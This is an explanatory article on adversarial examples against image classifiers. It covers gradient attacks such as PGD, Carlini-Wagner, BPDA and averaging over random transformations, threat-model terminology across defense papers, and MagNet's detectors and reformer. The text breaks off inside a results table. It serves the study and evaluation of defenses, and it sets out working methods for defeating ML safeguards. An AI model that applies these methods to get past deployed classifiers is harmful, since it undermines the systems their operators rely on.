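# Adversarial defenses tested only against attackers who do not know about them

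## Adversarial examples and the defenses placed around a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning system give a wrong answer. In the best-studied cases, the input is an image that looks unchanged to a person but gets a different label from the classifier. Since 2013 researchers have proposed many defenses against such images. A common kind leaves the classifier as it is and adds a component that either rejects suspicious images or cleans every image before the classifier receives it. Many of these defenses did well in tests against an attacker who did not know about them. The testers computed adversarial images for the unprotected classifier, fed them to the protected one and counted how many were still misclassified. When other researchers computed the images for the protected system, much of the protection often disappeared.

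### What a classifier computes

To a neural network an image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for the brightness of each pixel, or three per pixel if the image is in colour. The network passes this list through its layers and produces one score for each class it knows. These scores are the logits, written $Z(x)$ for an image $x$. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, so that one can read them as probabilities:

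$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The label $C(x)$ is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit. Suppose a network classifies images as one of three digits and gives an image the logits 9 for "7", 6 for "1" and 2 for "4". The softmax turns these into probabilities of roughly 95, 5 and 0.1 per cent, so the label is "7".

Most experiments on defenses use three image datasets. MNIST has 70,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

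### Small changes and how to measure them

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would give it a label of their choice. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. MNIST digits under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them still got the right label about half the time, while digits with a computed change about a sixteenth as large never did.

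*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traced the weakness to the way networks add up their inputs. If a unit multiplies each of $n$ pixels by a weight of average size $m$, an attacker who shifts every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the unit's total by $\epsilon m n$. This change grows with the number of pixels, so it can be large even when no single pixel changes visibly.

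Whether a change is small depends on how you measure it. The usual measures are the $L_p$ norms, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines as $\|v\|_p = (\sum_i |v_i|^p)^{1/p}$, where $v$ is the list of changes to the pixels. The table shows four of these norms for two changes to an MNIST image, which has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels.

| Measure | Meaning | All 784 pixels shift by 0.1 | One pixel goes from 0 to 1 |
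|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of pixels that differ | 784 | 1 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 78.4 | 1 |
| L2 | ordinary (Euclidean) length of the change | 2.8 | 1 |
| L-infinity | largest change to any one pixel | 0.1 | 1 |

The faint grey veil is the smaller change under L-infinity, and the single dot is the smaller change under the other three measures. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the measures matches human perception exactly.

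*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines $x'$ as an adversarial example for a natural image $x$ if the classifier gets $x'$ wrong and the distance between the two images, under a chosen measure, is at most some small limit $\epsilon$. The attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do and targeted if the attacker wants one particular label $t$. Some researchers report robustness by fixing $\epsilon$ and measuring the classifier's worst-case performance within that limit. Others set no limit and report the average distance to the nearest adversarial example, where a higher number means a more robust classifier.

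### Searching for an adversarial example

All the attacks in this section use the network's gradient. For a given image, the gradient has one number per pixel, which is the rate at which some chosen quantity changes as the pixel gets brighter. Anyone who has the network's parameters can compute the gradient quickly.

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, shifts every pixel by $\epsilon$ in a single step, up or down, whichever raises the network's loss (a number that is high when the network does badly on the true label). With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, it made one of their networks mislabel 89.4 per cent of the images.

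Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of the same kind, moving the image back within the permitted distance whenever a step takes it outside. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, so they treat it as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as still the standard benchmark attack.

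Carlini and Wagner's attack, usually shortened to C&W, has no fixed distance limit. It looks for the smallest change that produces the target label $t$, and in its L2 form it minimizes

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The term $\|x' - x\|_2^2$ is the squared L2 distance between the altered image and the original, and it keeps the change small. The term $\ell(x')$ pushes the classification toward the target label. It contains the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target class. For the image above, with "1" as the target, that difference is 9 − 6 = 3. As the attack raises the logit of "1" and lowers that of "7", the difference falls, and once it is below zero the network outputs "1".

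The confidence setting $\kappa$ (kappa) determines how far the logit of "1" must lead the others before the term stops falling. With $\kappa = 0$, the term reaches its minimum of zero once the logit of "1" equals that of "7", so the result is an image that the network only just mislabels. With $\kappa = 20$, the term keeps falling until the logit of "1" leads every other by 20, which requires a larger change to the image.

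The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. If it is too small, the distance term dominates and the label never changes. If it is too large, the search moves too quickly towards the target label and ends further from the original than necessary. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but made needlessly large changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore find the smallest workable $c$ by binary search, raising it when the attack fails and lowering it when the attack succeeds.

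For each value of $c$, the program minimizes the expression by gradient descent. It starts near the original image, computes how the expression changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the expression, and repeats this thousands of times. Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, so the program writes each one as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i) + 1)$, which lies in that range whatever $w_i$ is, and adjusts $w_i$ instead. The label term uses logits instead of probabilities because the probability of a wrong class is almost flat around a clean image. With probabilities, a value of $c$ large enough to get the search moving would be, by Carlini and Wagner's estimate, about a million times too large by the end.

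In tests, the attack made the classifier assign a randomly chosen wrong label to every image. The mean L2 distance between the original and altered images was 1.76 on MNIST, 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on ImageNet. Changing three pixels of an MNIST digit from black to white gives an L2 distance of 1.73.

### Transfer

An attacker does not always need access to the network he wants to fool, because an image that one network mislabels will often fool another. Researchers call this transfer. Szegedy and colleagues measured it on MNIST. Changes computed for a network with two layers of 200 units caused an error rate of 20.3 per cent in a network with two layers of 100 units. In the other direction, the rate was 6.6 per cent. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network. Across all their pairs of models, the rate ranged from 2 to 87 per cent, so transfer occurred but was unreliable.

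Adversarial images transfer more reliably between networks when they are built to be misclassified with higher confidence. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, computed adversarial images for one and tested them on the other. The success rate rose steadily as they raised the confidence parameter $\kappa$ from 0 to 20, where it was close to 100 per cent. Against a network protected by defensive distillation, a training method meant to make attacks harder, they needed $\kappa = 40$ to reach a similar rate. MNIST results may overstate how well attacks transfer, since *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) reports relatively low transfer between ImageNet networks compared with earlier work on MNIST. Researchers are still studying what causes transfer, and *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) cites work that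 links it to the complexity of the models and to changes that line up with their weights.

If adversarial images computed on an unprotected network also fool the protected one, an attacker can find them without using the protected network. Carlini and Wagner concluded that any effective defense must prevent this transfer. A defense that does so can still fail against an attacker who searches on the protected system itself.

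### Detectors and preprocessors

A detector gives each input a score and rejects the input if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021), the model outputs the classifier's answer if a certainty score $M(x)$ is at least $t$, and "don't know" otherwise. The score may come from a second neural network trained to separate clean images from adversarial ones, or from a statistical test. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more clean images, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, a study of ten detection methods, Carlini and Wagner (2017) recommend reporting at least the share of attacks caught when 1 per cent of clean images trigger an alarm.

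A preprocessor alters every image, without rejecting any, to try to remove the attacker's change while leaving enough of the picture for the classifier to recognize. One of the ten methods blurs the image slightly by replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 square around it. Some defenses combine a preprocessor with a detector. MagNet, which Meng and Chen published in 2017, uses a detector against large changes and a preprocessor, called a "reformer", against small ones.

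A combined defense succeeds on an adversarial image if it either rejects the image or labels it correctly. Testers usually report the share of images handled in either way as the defended accuracy.

### The defended classifier as one function

Seen from outside, the parts vanish. An image goes in, and a label or a rejection comes out. If $D$ is the detector's alarm score, $\tau$ its threshold, $r$ the preprocessor and $C$ the original classifier, the whole system is

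$$g(x) = \begin{cases} \text{reject} & \text{if } D(x) > \tau \\ C(r(x)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

MagNet has this form. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes it as a detector followed by a reformer and then the classifier. A defense is a pure detector if $r$ leaves the image unchanged, and a pure preprocessor if the detector never flags an input.

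Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses the same view to define robustness when rejection is allowed. The system is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Requiring a correct label on $x$ rules out a defense that rejects everything.

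Tramèr proved that the option to reject inputs helps robustness less than one might expect. A detector that is robust at distance $\epsilon$ can be converted into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at $\epsilon/2$. If the detector rejects an altered image that lies within $\epsilon/2$ of the original, the classifier searches the images within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered one for any that the detector accepts, and uses the label the detector gives there. The search must find something, because the original is among the candidates and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds lies within $\epsilon$ of the original, where the detector never accepts an image with a wrong label. The search would take far too long in practice, but the conversion allows a check on published claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 detectors and found that for 12 of them the reported figures implied a classifier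 far more robust than the best known.

The single function also gives the attacker something to attack. The blur is a fixed layer of the kind that image networks already contain, so one can write $F'(x) = F(\mathrm{blur}(x))$ and run the C&W attack on $F'$ without changing a line of it. A detector takes slightly more work. In the study of the ten methods, Carlini and Wagner treat "adversarial" as one more class alongside the $N$ ordinary ones and give it the logit

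$$G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) \cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

Here $Z_F$ stands for the classifier's logits and $Z_D$ for the detector's output, which is positive when the detector flags the image. As long as the largest ordinary logit is positive, $G$ outputs the extra class exactly when the detector flags the image. So an image that $G$ assigns to a wrong ordinary class has both fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

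Carlini and Wagner's tests of the blur show how much it matters whether the attacker knows about a defense. They first computed low-confidence images for the bare network $F$, at a mean L2 distance of 2.05, and sent them to the blurred network $F'$. The blur stopped 80 per cent of them, and images computed for $F$ survived it only when the distortion was tripled. Then they ran the attack on $F'$ itself, and it needed no more distortion than it had against the undefended network. The two experiments used the same blur and the same attack algorithm, and differed only in the function that the attacker fed into the search. A researcher who ran only the experiment with images made for $F$ could truthfully report that the blur stops four low-confidence attacks in five. The question is what, if anything, a reader can conclude from that figure about the security of the blurred classifier.

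## What the attacker knows: unaware, grey-box and full-knowledge attackers

An attacker who computes images for the bare network does not know about the blur, and one who computes them for the blurred network does. A figure from a test against one kind of attacker may be wrong for another. In their study of the ten detection methods, Carlini and Wagner defined three kinds of attacker, and later researchers often refer to these definitions even when they use other terms.

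### Three attackers and three tests

All three attackers have the classifier $F$ and its parameters. They differ in what they know about the detector $D$.

- The unaware attacker, whom Carlini and Wagner call the zero-knowledge adversary, computes adversarial examples for $F$ and does not know that $D$ is there. Other researchers call him "oblivious".
- The grey-box attacker, their limited-knowledge adversary, knows which kind of detector protects the network and how the defender trained it. He has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data.
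- The full-knowledge attacker, their perfect-knowledge adversary, also has the detector's parameters and tries to fool $F$ and evade $D$ at the same time.

These differences determine which function each attacker can search on. The full-knowledge attacker searches on the defended classifier, $g$. The unaware attacker searches on $C$, the classifier without its defense. The grey-box attacker builds a stand-in, $\hat g$, with a detector he trained himself, searches on that, and hopes the images transfer to $g$.

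Carlini and Wagner describe a test for each attacker. For the unaware attacker, testers run the C&W attack on the network without the detector and count how many of the resulting images the detector catches. For the full-knowledge attacker, they write a new loss function that is low only when an image both fools the classifier and passes the detector. For the grey-box attacker, they train a substitute detector the same way as the original, on a separate training set of similar size and quality. They then attack the substitute with full access to it and check whether the resulting images also get past the original.

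The result of one test can determine the results of the others. An attacker who knows about a detector can ignore it, so a detector that misses the unaware attacker's images will miss the same images from any other attacker. A detector that withstands an attacker who has its parameters will also withstand one who lacks them. The grey-box test therefore adds information only about a defense that stops the unaware attacker and fails against the full-knowledge attacker. Carlini and Wagner expected any defense to pass the unaware test easily, but six of the ten they tested were much less effective on it than people had believed.

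Carlini and Wagner give the grey-box attacker access to the classifier because they want to measure how much security the detector adds. Some defenders train a single network to both classify and detect, so there is no separate classifier to give the attacker. For these defenses, Carlini and Wagner compare an attacker who has only black-box access to the unsecured network with one who has only black-box access to the secured network.

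### Where the definitions come from

Carlini and Wagner introduce their three attackers with the words "As done in Biggio et al.", but the paper they cite contains only two of them. In that paper, *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, first presented at a conference in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked programs that classify PDF files as harmless or malicious by counting certain keywords. An attacker can hardly remove keywords without breaking the file, but he can add them. The experiments measured how many he has to add before the program lets a malicious file through.

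Their perfect-knowledge attacker knows the features, the type of classifier and the trained model. Their limited-knowledge attacker knows the features and the type of classifier but lacks the trained model and its training data. He collects files, has the real classifier label them, trains a surrogate classifier on the labeled files and attacks the surrogate. With perfect knowledge, adding 5 to 10 keywords to a file was enough to get past a linear classifier almost every time. The limited-knowledge attacker succeeded only slightly less often, using a surrogate trained on 100 files.

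The paper does not include an unaware attacker, who would add little to its evaluation. The malware classifier is itself the security system, so an attacker unaware of it would send his file unaltered, and testing against him would just measure ordinary accuracy. Being unaware of the defense is a separate case only when a defender adds a component to a classifier that the attacker already has.

Carlini and Wagner seem to have added the unaware attacker themselves. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) says that they defined this attacker only to examine an extremely weak opponent and to show that some defenses fail even then. The grey-box attacker also changed, from one who lacks the classifier in the 2013 paper to one who has the classifier but lacks the detector in Carlini and Wagner's study.

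### One label, several attackers

Defense papers tend to use the terms "black-box", "gray-box" and "white-box", but the meanings vary from paper to paper. *Wild Patterns (2017)*, a survey of the field's first ten years, uses "white-box" for perfect knowledge and "gray-box" for limited knowledge, roughly as in the 2013 paper. Few of the defense papers follow this usage.

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, assume that every attacker knows the classifier completely. Their "blackbox" attacker does not know the defense's parameters, and their "graybox" attacker knows everything about the defense except its parameters. By these definitions every graybox attacker is also a blackbox attacker, but the tests separate the two. For the blackbox case, Meng and Chen ran published attacks on the bare classifier and passed the resulting images to MagNet, which tests an attacker unaware of the defense. *On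 The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) calls this an "oblivious attack setting". Carlini and Wagner, in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), describe MagNet as a defense under the "grey box" threat model. The first description fits the main tests, and the second fits the more ambitious claim.

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) uses "gray-box" in nearly the opposite sense, for an attacker who has the classifier's architecture and parameters but does not know about the defense. The defense alters images before classification, for instance by rebuilding them from patches of clean photographs. Guo and colleagues say in their introduction that they want defenses that still work when the attacker has information about them, but their gray-box tests cannot show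 that a defense does this. They also tried white-box attacks, which failed, according to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018).

Two 2021 papers still used "gray-box" as Guo and colleagues had. *DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021), whose defense rejects or reconstructs images much as MagNet does, defines a "gray-box adversary" as one who knows the unsecured model but is unaware of the defense. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) generates its "gray-box" images from the parameters of a model trained on benign images.

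Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, put a denoising network (HGD) in front of a classifier. They call an attack "white-box" if the attacker computes the adversarial images on that classifier, alone or together with others, and "black-box" if the attacker uses a different network. Neither definition takes the denoiser into account. In a footnote, they concede that Carlini and Wagner would call their white-box attacks oblivious. In the abstract, they claim robustness to white-box attacks without this qualification.

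*Shield (2018)* combines JPEG compression with several retrained networks that vote on the label. Its "gray-box" attacker knows even less than the one in Guo and colleagues' tests. According to *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019), he knows the architecture of the networks but not their weights or any of the defensive measures. Cornelius and colleagues tested Shield against stronger attackers, including "TM-Gray2", who knows the defense and its settings but has to train his own networks.

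Pixel Deflection is harder to classify. This defense replaces some pixels with randomly chosen neighbours and then smooths the result. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) define a white-box attacker as one who can see the classification model's weights, but this definition does not specify whether the attacker also knows about the deflection. They made the defense non-differentiable partly because they knew attackers can take gradients through a defense. Athalye and Carlini used the usual meaning of "white-box" and assumed the attacker knew the defense as well.

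| Authors' label | Has the classifier's parameters | Knows that the defense is there | Has the defense's parameters | Corresponds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and Chen: "blackbox" | yes | left open; not used in the tests | no | unaware, as tested |
| Meng and Chen: "graybox" | yes | yes | no | grey-box |
| Guo and colleagues: "gray-box" | yes | no | no | unaware |
| Liu and colleagues: "gray-box" | yes | no | no | unaware |
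| Liao and colleagues: "white-box" | yes | no | no | unaware |
| *Shield*: "gray-box" | no, architecture only | no | no | unaware, without the full classifier |
| Cornelius and colleagues: "TM-Gray2" | no, architecture only | yes | settings, no network weights | grey-box, without the full classifier |
| Prakash and colleagues: "white-box" | yes | not stated | not stated | unclear |
| Athalye and colleagues: "white-box" | yes | yes | yes, but not the random draws | full-knowledge |

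Five papers thus use three different labels for tests of an unaware attacker. *Shield* claims to eliminate up to 98 per cent of "gray-box" attacks, and MagNet reports 80 per cent accuracy under "graybox" attack, but only the attacker in the MagNet tests knew that there was a defense. A reader who compared the two figures without knowing this might take Shield for the stronger defense.

The table also shows that a single scale from black to white cannot work, because an attacker's knowledge of the classifier can vary separately from their knowledge of the defense. The "white-box" attacker of Liao and colleagues has the classifier's weights but doesn't know about the denoiser. The TM-Gray2 attacker knows how Shield works and has none of its weights. Neither knows everything the other knows, so a defense could stop either one and fail against the other.

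Athalye and colleagues observed that researchers were using the same terms to mean different things. Instead of redefining the terms, they list what a defender might reveal or keep secret: the architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, and the randomness at test time, for which the attacker may know the actual values or only the distribution. If the weights are secret, the defender should also state whether the attacker may send queries and what those queries return.

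### The threat model and the attack that testers ran

An unaware attacker differs from one who knows about the defense but runs a generic attack. Carlini and Wagner blur this difference. Their introduction describes the weakest test as a generic attack that takes no special measures to fool a detector, while their formal definition requires that the attacker not know the detector exists. If the generic attack runs on the bare classifier, both descriptions lead to the same images. But an attacker who knows about the defense could also run a published algorithm on the whole defended system.

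Athalye and Carlini used their knowledge of HGD only to choose which function to attack. The denoiser is a differentiable network without randomness, so they joined it to the classifier and ran unmodified PGD on the pair, which reduced accuracy to 0 per cent.

For Pixel Deflection, this was not enough, because swapping pixels is not a differentiable operation and gives the search no useful gradient. Athalye and Carlini used a technique called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Suppose the system computes $f(r(x))$, where $r$ is a preprocessor that has no usable gradient but returns an image close to its input. The attacker runs the image through $r$ and $f$ as usual to see what the system outputs. When he computes the gradient, he pretends that $r$ returned its input unchanged:

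$$\nabla_x f(r(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=r(\hat x)}$$

Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors matter little and the search still arrives at an adversarial example.

Both attacks are adaptive as Athalye and colleagues define the term. The attacker constructs an adaptive attack after the defender has completely specified the defense, uses what he knows about the defense, and is restricted only by the threat model. If the defender changes the defense after the test, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive and the tester has to attack the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on its test data.

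An adaptive attack does not require full knowledge of the defense. A grey-box attacker can carry one out by training a substitute for the defense, using only what his threat model lets him know. An unaware attacker cannot, because he knows nothing about the defense. Even an attacker who knows every parameter can run an attack that doesn't use them, so "white-box" and "adaptive" are not names for the same attacker, as Liu and colleagues treat them.

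A security claim covers every attack its threat model allows, including attacks nobody has invented yet, but an evaluation covers only the attacks someone tried. One successful attack refutes the claim, while a failed attack supports it only to the extent that it was a serious attempt.

The way that testers combine several attacks matters as well. Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the best attack for each image. Let $s_a(x_i)$ be 1 if the system rejects or correctly labels the result of attack $a$ on image $x_i$, and 0 if the attack succeeds. The defended accuracy over $N$ images is then

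$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{a}\, s_a(x_i)$$

Suppose one attack fools the system on the first 50 of 100 images and a second attack fools it on the other 50. Each attack alone gives a defended accuracy of 50 per cent, but an attacker who can use both reduces it to 0.

Meng and Chen tested their MagNet defense against a weaker attacker than their threat model allows. Their graybox attacker knows how they trained the defense, so he could train many autoencoders of his own (the networks MagNet uses to rebuild images) and search for an image that fools all of them. In their test, the attacker computed each image against a single autoencoder. They say they assume he cannot feasibly mislead all possible autoencoders, but they did not test this.

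### Attackers who do not fit the definitions

The three definitions leave out an attacker who suspects there is a defense but does not know which one. This attacker falls between the unaware attacker and the grey-box attacker, who knows the method and its training. Athalye and Carlini think any serious attacker would at least consider that there might be a defense and try to get around it.

An attacker who suspects a defense but knows nothing more about it can simply raise the confidence setting $\kappa$, because images with a larger margin transfer better. Athalye and colleagues tried this against a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how far an input lies from its neighbours. They made high-confidence images on the original classifier, without using any knowledge of the detector, and the detector failed to pick them out. Anyone can raise $\kappa$, so this attacker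 is best grouped with the unaware one. A tester who runs only low-confidence attacks has therefore not covered even the unaware attacker.

An attacker who can send images to the system and see its outputs can train a surrogate model on them, like the limited-knowledge attacker of Biggio and colleagues. Because those outputs already include the effect of the defense, the surrogate imitates the defended system even if the attacker never learns what the defense is. Carlini and Wagner's three definitions don't cover queries, which is a good reason to state query access separately, as Athalye and colleagues do.

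A randomized defense makes a new random choice each time it classifies an image. Athalye and colleagues count an attacker as white-box if he knows how the defense makes that choice, but not its outcome. An attacker who computes his image against a single random choice has this knowledge but doesn't use it. A defense by Xie and colleagues resizes each image at random to between 299 and 330 pixels a side, then pads it at random to 331, which allows about 12,500 different patterns. Xie and colleagues attacked a small set of fixed patterns, and the defense still had 32.8 per cent accuracy. They dismissed an attack on many more patterns as computationally impossible.

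Athalye and colleagues instead searched for an image that works on average over the patterns. They used the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla \Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} f(t_j(x))\Big] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla f(t_j(x))$$

Here $t_1, \dots, t_k$ are transformations drawn at random. At each step the attack drew a new set, averaged the gradients and moved the image along the average. Accuracy fell to 0, even though an attack counted as successful only if the system mislabelled the image ten times out of ten. Both tests used the same threat model, but the defense's original evaluation had attacked too few patterns.

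MagNet picks one of eight autoencoders at random. The attacker in Meng and Chen's graybox test is harder to classify because he has the trained parameters of one autoencoder, which a grey-box attacker should not have, but ignores the other seven, which a full-knowledge attacker would not do. The test measures how well adversarial images transfer from one autoencoder to another.

An attacker with full access can also fail by optimizing the wrong loss function. Carlini and Wagner warn that the obvious loss function often makes a defense look much more robust than it is. A loss built on probabilities can fail because no value of $c$ works, and the detector's part of the loss can fail the same way, so they gave the detector's extra class a logit on the same scale as those of the ordinary classes. A tester who skipped that step would still have every parameter, and could report in good faith that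 a full-knowledge attack had failed.

Comparing attackers sometimes exposes such failures, because an attacker who knows more should never do worse. Thermometer encoding, a defense proposed by Buckman and colleagues, turns the brightness of each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Buckman and colleagues wrote a special attack for the encoded images, and a network that they had also trained on adversarial examples kept 80 per cent accuracy against it. Attack images made on a different network, without access to the defended one, lowered the defended network's accuracy to 67 per cent. Athalye and colleagues took this as a sign that the special attack was searching badly. They replaced the encoding's steps with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30 per cent.

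## MagNet: how it works and what its authors claimed

Dongyu Meng, of ShanghaiTech University, and Hao Chen, of the University of California, Davis, presented MagNet at a computer-security conference in 2017. Other researchers had built detectors by training a network on both normal and adversarial images. Meng and Chen objected that such a network learns to recognize the attack that produced its training images and may miss others. They cited a detector that flagged many normal images as adversarial when trained on slightly altered images, and missed slight alterations when trained on heavily altered ones. They wanted MagNet to learn from normal images alone. They also wanted it to leave the classifier unchanged, so that anyone could add it to a network already in use.

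MagNet's threat model assumes that the defender knows nothing about how the attacker makes adversarial images. This rules out testing the defense on an attack used to develop it, a common practice that makes defenses look stronger than they are. In the main tests, however, the attacker knows nothing about MagNet either.

### Near to and far from normal images

One can treat an MNIST image as a point in a space with 784 dimensions, one for each pixel. Almost every point in that space looks like static. Handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways, such as slant and stroke thickness, and many researchers suppose that they lie on a thin, curved surface in that space, called a manifold. Meng and Chen hypothesize that the normal images for a task lie on a manifold and that adversarial images lie off it.

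In this view, a classifier can go wrong in two ways. An image may lie far from the manifold, such as one that contains no digit, but the classifier must still name one of the ten digits. Or the image may lie close to the manifold, in a region where the classifier saw no training images and guesses badly. MagNet rejects images that lie far away and pulls nearby ones back towards the manifold. Meng and Chen compare the manifold to a magnet and images to iron particles, which the magnet attracts only when they are near.

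The MagNet paper calls an image adversarial if it does not occur naturally and the classifier's label disagrees with human judgement, which may be that the image shows none of the classes. This definition sets no limit on the image's distance from a normal one. Rejecting an image counts as correct only if the image is adversarial, so every false alarm on a normal image lowers accuracy.

### The autoencoder

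Nobody can measure the distance to the manifold directly, so MagNet estimates it with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to copy its input to its output. An encoder turns the image into an internal representation, often a more compact one, and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. Training minimizes the average squared difference between each image and its copy:

$$L = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \|x - ae(x)\|_2^2$$

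Here $X$ is the set of training images and $ae(x)$ is the autoencoder's copy of $x$. Because $X$ contains only normal images, the autoencoder should copy normal images well and unfamiliar ones badly.

How much of the manifold such a network can learn depends on its design, and Meng and Chen's networks were very small. Their CIFAR-10 autoencoder has three layers of 3 × 3 filters and no narrow layer in the middle, so each pixel of the copy depends only on the 7 × 7 square around it in the original. The network therefore cannot detect whether a whole picture looks like a frog. It probably works more like a trained smoothing filter, especially since Meng and Chen trained it to remove faint random noise. On MNIST they used two designs, one of which halves the resolution inside the network and so has to compress the image.

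### Two kinds of detector

The simpler detector uses the reconstruction error, the size of the difference between an image and its copy:

$$E(x) = \|x - ae(x)\|_p$$

The detector rejects the image if $E(x)$ exceeds a threshold. Meng and Chen chose what share of normal images could be wrongly rejected, then set the threshold by running the detector on 5,000 normal images kept out of training. On MNIST they allowed each detector a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, or five of the 5,000 images. The larger the norm's $p$, the more $E(x)$ depends on the worst single pixel rather than on all of them. They used one detector with $p = 1$ and one with $p = 2$ on MNIST, and a single detector with $p = 1$ on CIFAR-10.

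An adversarial image with a very small change can have an ordinary reconstruction error. For CIFAR-10 Meng and Chen added a detector that consults the classifier. It compares the probabilities that the classifier gives to the image, $F(x)$, with those it gives to the copy, $F(ae(x))$. A normal image and its copy look nearly alike to the classifier, whereas an adversarial image may get "cat" and its copy "dog". The detector measures the disagreement with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart:

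$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M = \frac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

In practice the measure failed when the classifier was very sure of itself. Suppose an image has the logits 30, 10 and 0, and its copy has 20, 12 and 0. The lead of the top class has shrunk from 20 to 8, but the softmax gives the top class more than 99.9 per cent in both cases, and the divergence is only about 0.0001. Meng and Chen therefore divide the logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

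$$F_T(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

With $T = 10$, the top class has a probability of 84 per cent for the image and 63 per cent for the copy, and the divergence rises to about 0.03. A low temperature worked better on low-confidence attacks and a high one on high-confidence attacks, so Meng and Chen used two such detectors, with $T = 10$ and $T = 40$. They allowed a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each of these and 0.5 per cent for the reconstruction-error detector.

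### The reformer, and the order of the parts

The reformer is also an autoencoder, and the classifier receives its output instead of the original image. Meng and Chen considered adding random noise instead, but noise alters normal and adversarial images alike. An autoencoder should leave normal images almost unchanged and move adversarial ones towards the manifold of normal images. The classifier is not trained on reformed images.

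An image meets the detectors first, in its original form. If any detector raises an alarm, MagNet rejects the image. Otherwise it discards the original and classifies the copy. If one writes $J_T(x)$ for the divergence between $F_T(x)$ and $F_T(ae(x))$, the CIFAR-10 system is

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} \text{reject} & \text{if } \|x - ae(x)\|_1 > t_1 \text{ or } J_{10}(x) > t_2 \text{ or } J_{40}(x) > t_3 \\ C(ae(x)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

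The formula uses one symbol for all the autoencoders, though the detectors and the reformer may use different ones. To succeed, an adversarial image must pass every detector, and the classifier must still mislabel the reformer's reconstruction of it. The autoencoders, the divergence and the classifier are all differentiable, so an attacker who has their parameters can compute gradients through the whole chain.

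### The tests against an unaware attacker

Meng and Chen ran ten published attacks on the bare classifier and passed the resulting images to MagNet. The attacks were versions of four methods: the fast gradient sign method; the iterative method, which repeats the fast gradient step in small moves; DeepFool, which approximates the classifier by straight boundaries and steps over the nearest one; and the C&W attack. All were untargeted, which favours the attacker because untargeted images need smaller changes and transfer better. The table gives the percentage of adversarial images handled correctly by the bare classifier alone and with MagNet.

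| Attack | Measure | MNIST, bare | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, bare | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, smaller limit | L-infinity | 96.8 | 100.0 | 46.0 | 99.9 |
| Fast gradient sign, larger limit | L-infinity | 91.1 | 100.0 | 40.5 | 100.0 |
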